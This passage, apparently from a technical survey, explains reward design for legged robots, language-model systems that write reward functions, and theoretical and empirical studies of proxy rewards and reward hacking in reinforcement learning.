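Margolis and Agrawal took the opposite approach and specified the gait in detail, but let the user choose it after training. Their quadruped receives eight numbers along with its speed command. Three set the timing between the feet, and the others set the stepping frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and how high the feet swing. During training, these numbers vary and the robot is rewarded for matching them. One policy can then trot, bound or hop with all four feet together.

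They also trained a policy without the gait commands or the six associated reward terms. At 1 m/s, this policy used 35 W, while the commanded trot used 24 W. At 3 m/s, they used 102 W and 98 W, a difference well within the variation between measurements. The policy without gait commands could also have trotted at 1 m/s, but its reward penalised torque and joint speed, not power, and training produced a gait that used more energy than necessary.

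Specifying the gait slightly reduced tracking on flat ground. The trotting policy earned 92% of the maximum for forward speed and 70% for turning, compared with 94% and 76% for the policy with no specified gait. On randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high, which were not part of either policy's training, the trotting robot stayed up for 88% of the test on average, compared with 83% for the other.

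For their gait-matching reward, Margolis and Agrawal calculated where each foot should land from the robot's speed and turning rate, because rewarding a fixed distance between the feet would have penalised fast turns. Their method also needs a human operator to pick a suitable gait. With an operator, the robot crawled under a bar 22 cm high, which the free policy could not do because it had settled on a single body height.

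### Varied terrain

Training on varied ground can replace a reward term. To keep a robot from dragging its feet, a designer can reward it for lifting them or train it on ground where dragging them makes it trip. Fu and colleagues used such ground and got higher steps without a reward term for foot height.

Heess and colleagues went further by changing the obstacles while keeping each body's reward the same. Their planar walker, which is much like the running example, learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although its reward had no term for either behaviour.

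The terrain has to be easy enough for the robot to succeed occasionally by chance. Heess and colleagues found that a representative walker learned faster when the hurdles grew along the course than when high and low hurdles came in random order. The robots also needed measurements of the ground ahead, which a simulator supplies exactly but a real robot has to estimate.

Terrain separates only those gaits that cope differently with it. A strong one-legged hopper might clear the hurdles as well as a walker does.

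### Humanoids with fewer than ten terms

In December 2025, Seo and colleagues reported training two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with fewer than ten reward terms. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card. The reward contains

- tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate
- a target height for the swinging foot
- a penalty for leaving a default pose
- penalties for feet that cross or are not parallel
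- a constant reward for staying up
- a penalty for tilting the torso
- a penalty for changing the action quickly.

The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, which solves much the same problem as the rising penalties of Hwangbo and colleagues. Robots learned with these terms under both algorithms that Seo and colleagues recommend and under an older one, PPO, though PPO was slower and struggled when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds.

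The policies also ran on the real robots. The team shows the G1 dancing for more than two minutes, lifting a box and performing a motion labelled "push", using a different short reward for following recorded human movement. They report no fall rates or tracking errors for the hardware, and their learning curves for walking show only the speed reward, so the evidence that the movement is natural comes from the video.

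### Is it the reward or the rest of the set-up?

A count of reward terms leaves out much of what shapes a robot's movement. The default-pose penalty is one term, but it sets a preferred angle for every joint. Designers can also build preferences into the motor commands, the rules for ending an episode and the training data.

| Work | Reward terms | What else shaped the movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
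| Escontrela and colleagues, without style | 2 | Joint controllers, randomised physics | Vibration |
| Fu and colleagues | 3 | Joint targets close to a standing pose, episodes that end if the body tilts or sinks, uneven ground | Walk, trot and bounce |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | Eleven constraints, including a prescribed gait | Trot |
| Seo and colleagues | Fewer than 10 | Joint controllers, randomised physics, rough ground, symmetry | Walking on two humanoids |

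The vibrating quadruped shows that joint controllers and randomised physics (here, varying friction, mass and motor strength during training) are not enough on their own to prevent strange gaits. The tests by Fu and colleagues suggest that both the reward and the terrain matter, since removing either the energy term or the uneven ground ruined the gait. All their tests kept each leg joint's target within 0.4 radians (23°) of the standing pose, which may have excluded many strange gaits before the reward had any effect.

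Symmetry probably does less to prevent one-legged hopping than one might expect. Seo and colleagues add a mirror image of each recorded step to the training data, so that the policy learns to treat left and right alike. But a robot can follow that rule and still hop on one leg, as long as it hops on the left leg when its left foot is down and on the right leg in the mirrored situation. The default-pose penalty is more likely to discourage such a hop, because holding a leg up bends its joints away from the preferred angles at every step.

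Seo and colleagues did not remove these ingredients one at a time, so we cannot tell from their results how much the short reward contributed. A designer could test this by comparing a long reward with a short one, each with and without the pose penalty, randomised physics and mirrored data. Running all sixteen combinations with five random seeds each, at 15 minutes a run, would take 20 hours on one graphics card.

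## Writing rewards by trial and error, by people and by language models

Most designers write rewards by trial and error. They write a formula, train a policy, watch a video of the result, change a term and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 of them had worked this way. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written. To judge a reward, 18 watched the finished agent, while only six plotted the return. Thirteen had changed the reward because performance levelled off too low, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

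This loop reveals only the faults that appear in the runs a designer watches. A designer who always trains with the same algorithm may miss an exploit that a different algorithm would find.

### Looking for exploits with several learners

Tassa and colleagues ran several learning algorithms on every task in their suite to look for exploits. They added a task to the benchmark only if at least one algorithm also solved it correctly, and they put the tasks that none could solve in a separate set. Without this requirement, a task could seem free of exploits because no algorithm had learned anything on it.

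Their software can also colour the scene in proportion to the reward, so viewers can see when the robot is earning it. This display would have shown a high reward while the quadruped was diving onto its head.

The test was limited by the algorithms available in 2018. A stronger learner might find an exploit that those algorithms missed, so it makes sense to repeat the test when better ones appear.

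### Thirty experts and a reward of four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. All had used or studied reinforcement learning in some depth, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but only if the agent is not thirsty. At every step, there is a 10% chance that the agent becomes thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

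A sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger describes this goal exactly, and all available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants shaped their rewards. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy and comparing that policy's time without hunger with that of the best policy for the sparse reward. This separates faults in the reward from bad luck in training. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

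The participants made these mistakes even though the screen plotted the agent's time without hunger throughout training. The software picked a layout at random for each training run, so someone who trained four agents saw at most four of the twelve possible layouts. A reward that worked in those four could still fail in the others.

### Judging single steps when the learner adds them up

Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to participants' habit of ranking the four situations by how good each one seemed, which 83% of them did when setting the four reward values. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. This participant set the rewards to 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both.

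The ranking sounds sensible, but the learner maximises a sum of rewards. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and, on a lucky trip, the agent eats ten times before it becomes thirsty.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eats | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eats once more and becomes thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
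| Drinks | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

An agent that stays at the water and drinks for the same 29 steps earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. It never eats, yet it earns more than three times as much. Most trips are also less lucky, because the chance of covering nine steps without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the agent turns back whenever it becomes thirsty, it earns an average of −0.08 per step, against 0.3 for drinking. (These figures ignore discounting and assume that drinking prevents thirst for that step.)

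Lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty to below about −0.32 would remove the incentive to stay, because the average trip at this distance would then be worthwhile. This threshold depends on the length of the walk and the chance of thirst, so it can't be found just by ranking the situations.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for that situation. The reward worked when the food was nearby but failed when it was far away.

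The same habit can lead a designer to add the two-legged robot's height and speed terms, which rewards it for standing still.

### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward can also be tuned so closely to one algorithm or its settings that it works badly with others, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. To test for it, they trained a simple algorithm, Q-learning, on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed a setting and ranked them again.

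Booth and colleagues found that how well a reward worked depended on the learner's settings. The correlation between the two rankings of rewards would be close to 1 if the same rewards worked well for every learner. It was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. With one reward, agents averaged about 47 steps per episode without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 at 0.99.

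The discount factor is a less convincing test than the learning rate, because changing it also changes the learner's objective. A reward may encode the task at one discount factor but not at another. Each ranking is also based on ten training runs per reward, and the noise in those runs lowers the correlations somewhat.

Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that the participants had written. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best of these rewards was the plain sparse reward.

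Of the 22 participants whose rewards could be tested for overfitting, 15 (68%) met the study's definition. Each had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than the shuffled rankings, because the threshold for "clearly better" was only four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode, and a participant who had discarded several rewards had many chances to meet it. The test also left out the algorithm settings that the participant had chosen, and the final reward may well have been the best with those settings.

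Overfitting matters most when a designer copies a published reward but trains with a different algorithm. It can also distort research because researchers often use the same reward to measure success, as Booth and colleagues point out. They recommend keeping two rewards, one that specifies the task and another that helps a particular algorithm learn it.

### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the loop to a language model, GPT-4. They gave it a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and asked for a reward function in Python. The system then repeated four steps:

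1. The model writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. A success function supplied with the task scores the policies.
4. The model receives the best reward function, its success score and the values of its separate terms at several points during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues did five runs of five rounds for each task, so the system tried up to 400 rewards per task. When they fed back only the success score, without the values of the separate reward terms, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

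Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the tasks' designers on 29 simulated tasks, 20 of them for a pair of robot hands. They report that Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because their detailed results describe Eureka's rewards as equal or better on 15 of the 20 hand tasks and all nine others, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

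Eureka selected the winning reward in every round using the same success function that measured the result. The human designers had no comparable search over hundreds of candidates. However, Ma and colleagues used training settings that suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

An example in the paper shows what selection by success score can let through. In a reward for turning an object in the hand, the model added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Above a threshold speed of 0.5, the reward loses

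0.2 · exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5))

This penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. At a speed of 1 it is 0.016, and at 1.5 it is 0.001. The model penalized being far from a target with a decaying exponential, which suits a reward for being near one. A search that selects only for success can keep such a term as long as the hand still completes the task.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a success function may not match what people want. To explore this, they had a person describe the faults in a humanoid's running and gave the language model these comments instead of statistics. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and of the policy trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by human comments, although it ran slightly slower.

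### What targeted feedback repairs

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* studies why rewards written by language models fail. In its main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote rewards for grid-world tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal.

One common fault was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In one case, the model gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. The other was misreading the interface, for example by using the wrong number for an action or referring to a measurement that did not exist.

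The proposed repair starts with a short training run. If the average reward is high but the agent rarely succeeds, the program sends the model a warning about possible flooding. If the average reward and the success rate are both very low, the warning is that the guiding reward may be too weak. The model then revises its code, up to three times. The table shows the success rates after full training, averaged over ten runs.

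| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After feedback | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Feedback helped most on the two key tasks. On the other two, agents did best with no added reward at all.

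Further tests suggest that the diagnosis explains only part of the improvement. The prompts for revision also contained a general list of mistakes to avoid, which probably explains much of it. Success on the key tasks was 87.6% and 70.7% with the list but no specific diagnosis, and 68.6% and 11.5% with neither.

In a stricter test, the model received the same list and a complete description of the interface before its first attempt. The rewards used in the experiments no longer contained interface errors. Across three language models and the two key tasks, feedback then changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The easiest repair is therefore to explain the interface fully and list the known mistakes at the start.

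The diagnosis also failed on two simulated running robots. These tasks have no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside a high reward and warned of flooding every time. In response, the model removed useful reward terms. A corrected version based the diagnosis on the trend in the return, which stopped the false warnings but produced no reliable gain. On the one-legged hopper, training for longer with the original reward gave a return of 882, compared with 472 for the corrected method, which had a shorter final training run.

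### An agent that watches the behaviour

Numerical results alone don't show whether a robot pushed a box to a spot or threw it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents RDA, a system that also uses video. In RDA, GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After training, GPT-5 uses videos of the policy to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. It then revises the subtasks and the reward code.

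The instruction for one task was for a humanoid to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target. An early policy moved the package successfully every time, but did so by leaning on it with its torso. The language model detected the weak hand contact, rewrote the subtask to require both hands, and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. Over several rounds, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka's policy, which threw the package, scored 0.28.

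| Benchmark | Measure | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Follows the instruction | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reaches the goal | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Follows the instruction | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reaches the goal | 0.42 | slightly higher | 0.08 |

In a separate test on two of the tasks, video analysis made the largest difference, raising the score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks added only 0.02 to that score, but raised success from 0.83 to 1.

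However, another language model, GPT-4.1, rated videos to produce the instruction-following scores. RDA, unlike Eureka, had selected its rewards by a similar judgement, so the scores probably favour RDA. Lee and colleagues also wrote the humanoid instructions themselves, because the benchmark had none. The human-written rewards were never meant to enforce details such as gentle pushing.

The revised code for the package also contains a bell-curve term centred on a box speed of 0.4 m/s, with a scale of 0.4. A box that does not move earns 37% or 61% of the term's maximum, depending on how the code defines the scale. Human designers accidentally give the same kind of partial credit for standing still. RDA also struggled with a basketball task because the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it, the same problem as with the arm that held on to its Lego brick.

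### Models that design the whole task

To set up a learning task, someone has to choose the reward, what the policy observes, what its actions control and when an episode ends. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make all these choices from a written description. Their system, ARPG, has GPT-5.2 define the objective, variables, limits and reward in a fixed order, with checks along the way, before it writes any simulator code. They compared ARPG with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

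Each system attempted each task ten times. The table shows how many attempts produced code that ran, followed by how many produced a trained policy that passed a behavioural test.

| Task | ARPG | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10, 10 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 |
| Four-legged walking | 9, 9 | 8, 4 | 9, 0 |
| Humanoid walking | 7, 4 | 5, 1 | 9, 0 |
| Reach with an arm | 9, 9 | 3, 2 | 10, 3 |
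| Lift an object | 9, 4 | 6, 0 | 9, 0 |

Claude Code wrote working programs in 27 of its 30 attempts at walking and lifting, but none produced a successful policy, so a program that runs without errors is weak evidence of a good reward. The success rates are also uncertain because each task had only ten attempts. ARPG's four successes in ten at humanoid walking are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%.

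Je-Gal and colleagues inspected the coding agents' failed attempts and compiled a catalogue of faults:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Lifting reward locked behind a grasp test | The arm earns nothing for raising the object until a yes-or-no test counts it as grasped |
| Forward reward multiplied by posture | Speed counts in full only if the robot is already upright and facing the right way |
| Mismatched directions | The policy observes speed along its body, but the reward assumes speed along the ground |
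| Clash between reward and termination | A humanoid loses reward for crouching or touching the ground, and slightly more of either ends the episode |
| Height limit without a reference point | The episode ends if the object drops below a fixed height, which may not match the height of the table |

They did not correct each fault separately and retrain, so the causes in the catalogue are plausible but unproven. In one four-legged walking reward, for example, they blame the multiplication, which can leave the robot with little reward early in training. But the same formula adds 0.8 for being upright, 0.5 for facing forwards and 0.4 for keeping the right height, so a motionless robot receives 1.7 per step.

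Suppose a beginner moves at 0.5 m/s and scores 0.7 for both uprightness and heading. The forward term gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the posture terms give 1.31. If it also wobbles sideways and vertically at 0.2 m/s, it loses 0.16, which leaves 1.64, less than it would earn by standing still. If the forward term were not multiplied by the uprightness and heading scores, it would be 1, and this attempt would earn more than standing still.

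The grasp test closely resembles RDA's repair for the package, where the humanoid earned reward for moving the box only while both hands touched it. That repair probably worked partly because RDA could continue training from the previous round's best policy, which already moved the box and had some hand contact. An untrained arm almost never passes a grasp test, so a lifting reward that depends on passing it is as uninformative as a sparse reward.

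### Does the loop remove the gap or move it?

Automated search removes some of the gap between intended and achieved behaviour, because it can test far more rewards than a person would and discard those that leave a robot standing still. But the designer still has to supply a measure of success, which is a success function in Eureka and an instruction plus a model's judgement of a video in RDA. Much of the gap is therefore now between the behaviour the designer intended and the behaviour this measure counts as success.

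That can still be an improvement, because a success measure is easier to write than a reward. It only has to rank trained policies, so it can be sparse or take a lot of time or computation, and it doesn't have to give an untrained policy gradual feedback to learn from.

The test that Je-Gal and colleagues used for humanoid walking requires the robot, in at least 16 of 20 episodes, to stay up for 16 seconds, keep its base above 0.6 m, average at least 0.5 m/s, and remain upright and facing forwards. Like the two-legged robot's reward, the test has no condition that refers to the legs, so a steady one-legged hop would pass. A loop that used this test to choose a reward would therefore not favour walking over such a hop.

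A model that evaluates the video could reject the hop if the instruction rules it out and the model detects the difference. Lee and colleagues list imperfect perception of fine visual detail as a limitation of their system, and a policy can exploit a learned judge of video as it can any other proxy.

Even with a perfect measure of behaviour, a designer has to test a reward under enough different conditions. The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study could see exactly how long their agents went without hunger, yet more than half submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. For the two-legged robot, a designer would have to score each candidate reward on how the robot uses both legs, at several commanded speeds and from several starting positions.

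## Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning generally

A Gaussian height term, a success test and a language model's rating of a video are all proxies for the true reward. A designer chooses a proxy because it correlates with the true reward across the behaviour that the designer has seen or can imagine. The learner then searches for behaviour that scores higher on the proxy, and the correlation may not hold for the behaviour it finds. For example, a person whose torso moves along a corridor at normal height and 1 m/s is almost always walking on two legs, but a simulated robot with the same torso height and speed may have learned to hop.

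This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Since 2020, several theorems have made parts of the law precise for reinforcement learning.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe however the learner improves it. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy is therefore hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

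J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. The learner does not have to find these policies; it is enough that they exist.

Their example is a robot that cleans any selection of three rooms and earns a fixed reward for each.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
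| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it could also decide at random whether to clean a room. Under the proxy in the top row, cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen earns 0. The true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the worse policy now earns the higher proxy reward.

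Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every task with finitely many states and actions. If policies may act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give at least one of the two rewards no preferences at all. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Each policy is a point in the space of these visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which the return increases. Policies that may act at random fill a solid region, so from a point inside it a small change can go in any direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

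The conflict arises, for example, when the true reward is the two-legged robot's height term, which is a bell curve, and the proxy is a step function that equals 1 when the torso is above 0.5 m and 0 otherwise. As shown earlier, a robot slumped at 0.6 m raises its average height term by taking a gamble with equal chances of reaching 1.0 m and collapsing to 0.2 m. The same gamble lowers the average proxy reward from 1 to 0.5.

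The result still holds if we ignore policies with a low proxy reward or policies that act very randomly, because the remaining policies still fill a solid region of policy space. It changes only for certain smaller sets, such as a finite list. For any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, for example by treating two of them as equal. A designer choosing among ten saved policies has such a list, but the proxy they wrote is not guaranteed to be unhackable.

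Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts policies that no learner would reach, and it treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disastrous one. For the two-legged robot, the theorem means that no reward formula based on height and speed comes with a general guarantee, but it doesn't imply that training will go wrong.

### Leaving out something that shares a resource

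Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how bad the outcome can get when a proxy omits part of what people want. In their model, a person values several quantities that draw on a shared resource, and a machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of them.

A system that recommends content illustrates what can happen when a proxy leaves out some of what the designer values. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. The system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18. Maximising revenue plus engagement at first uses spare capacity and can take the system through the ideal state. But the proxy keeps rising until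 revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start.

In general, if the optimisation settles, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum, because the machine could otherwise trade a little of it for more of something in the proxy. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large when no quantity can grow or shrink without limit while the person's total utility stays above a fixed level.

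A reward for running as fast as possible resembles their model, with motor power as the shared resource and gearbox wear as a harm the reward leaves out. A target reward differs from the model, because their proof assumes that more of each rewarded quantity is always better. Once a robot exactly meets its height and speed targets, further gearbox wear neither raises nor lowers its reward. In practice, speed varies within a stride, so the robot can usually still reduce its error. The quadruped that vibrated forward tracked its commands slightly better than the calmer one but used several times as much energy.

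The model also gives a reason to revise rewards during development. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that a person who can update the proxy at regular intervals can benefit from the machine even when any fixed proxy would eventually do harm. Designers do this informally when they watch a video of the agent and change a reward term.

### The angle between two rewards

Optimising a proxy reward often improves performance on the true reward at first, then worsens it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with the same space of visit counts. They remove any part of the two rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then measure how different the rewards are by the angle between them. An angle of zero means both rewards rank all policies identically.

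An idealised learner that starts inside the region of possible policies moves straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the learner reaches the edge of the region, it has to turn and move along it. Its new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's, in which case the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

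This picture leads to a rule for stopping. Suppose the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, and the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ

The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of its steepest possible gain. With θ = 30°, the learner should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its steepest rate. With θ = 10°, it can continue until the rate falls to 17% of its steepest value.

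Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial tasks, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of task. The rule is pessimistic by design because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall.

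The 19.3% figure depends on how the experiment generated its rewards, so it is not an estimate for rewards that people write. The rule is also hard to use on a robot because it requires visit counts over all states and actions, which a designer can only approximate, and an upper limit on θ. If the designer sets that limit too low, the protection can fail completely.

### Staying close to a policy that already works

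*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, bases its definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies in practice. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, and it is hackable if optimising it fully leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. A mediocre result therefore doesn't count as hacking if it earns no less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and uses it to prove a guarantee for its repaired rewards.

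The main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward:

ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · (ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here ΔR and ΔP are the changes in average true and proxy reward per time step compared with the base policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. It is computed by dividing each situation's share of time under the new policy by its share under the base policy, averaging this ratio over the new policy's time steps, and subtracting 1.

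To apply this to the two-legged robot, suppose an earlier policy walks clumsily and its time steps fall into three kinds. The proxy is the product of the height and speed terms. Hopping scores slightly more than walking because it keeps a steadier speed.

| Kind of step | Share under the earlier policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on two legs | 60% | 0.90 | 1 |
| Stumbles | 39% | 0.30 | 0 |
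| Hops on one leg | 1% | 0.95 | 0 |

The earlier policy averages 0.67 on the proxy and 0.60 on the true reward, and the correlation between the two rewards is 0.98, which by most standards makes this an excellent proxy. The theorem gives the following limits for three new policies.

| New policy | Average proxy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks | 0.900 | 0.67 | at least +0.31 | +0.40 |
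| Walks 90% of the time, hops 10% | 0.905 | 1.35 | at least +0.28 | +0.30 |
| Always hops | 0.950 | 99 | at least −0.61 | −0.60 |

A learner that maximises the proxy alone chooses permanent hopping, even though the correlation is 0.98. Based on the theorem, a suitable penalty to subtract is λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²), or 0.064 here. With this penalty, permanent walking scores 0.85 and permanent hopping 0.31. The best policy under the penalised score still hops about 2% of the time.

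Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a real controller. The formula requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but nobody has written the true reward down. A designer could estimate the correlation by watching the earlier policy and scoring a sample of steps, but a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no hops. Such a sample would give a correlation of exactly 1 and a recommended penalty of zero.

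A single time step also does not show whether a robot is walking or hopping, so the state has to include recent foot contacts. A larger problem is that a real robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously instead of falling into three kinds of step, so a new gait may pass through almost no states that the earlier policy visited. χ² is then enormous or infinite, and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the new gait is a better walk. Finally, the method needs an earlier policy that already walks, and the guarantee applies only to the simulator or robot on which the designer took the measurements.

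*Correlated Proxies* handles continuous states by training a second network to estimate how unfamiliar the behaviour is. The next table compares true rewards in four tasks. Higher rewards are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on unfamiliar actions | Penalty on unfamiliar states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
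| Epidemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Penalising only unfamiliar actions fails for insulin because small differences add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks normal at any given moment but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Small changes in a robot's joint commands can similarly add up to a different gait. The table shows results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer without a true reward could not choose the strength this way and would have to rely on the theoretical value or on inspection.

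### Stronger learners and sudden drops

The traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks come from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. To test whether stronger learners exploit a faulty proxy more, they wrote nine proxies for simulated tasks and trained policies of different strengths on each. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

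| Task | Proxies | True reward fell with size | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the other traffic would not have to slow down. Suppose twenty cars travel at 20 m/s and one merging car slows everybody to 18 m/s. If that car waits on the ramp forever, the average speed of all 21 cars is about 19 m/s instead of 18, even though the waiting car never finishes its journey.

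The sudden drops are hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues also found that most proxies, including some that learners exploited, were clearly and positively correlated with the true reward. Greater capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully and scored more points. But in the same game, longer training with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

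Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on whether health or cost is treated as the true reward. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the patient's expected costs as the true reward, so they counted it as a failure when larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin. *Correlated Proxies* later used the same simulator but treated health as the true reward and a score that favours cheaper treatment as the proxy.

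Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small policy that a person had approved. None of the detectors they report in detail was reliable, since each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five test sets. Two years later, *Correlated Proxies* used a similar comparison to penalise policies during training instead of checking them afterwards. By 2026, researchers were studying the same problem with rewards that neural networks produce from camera images.

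### When success and failure rise together

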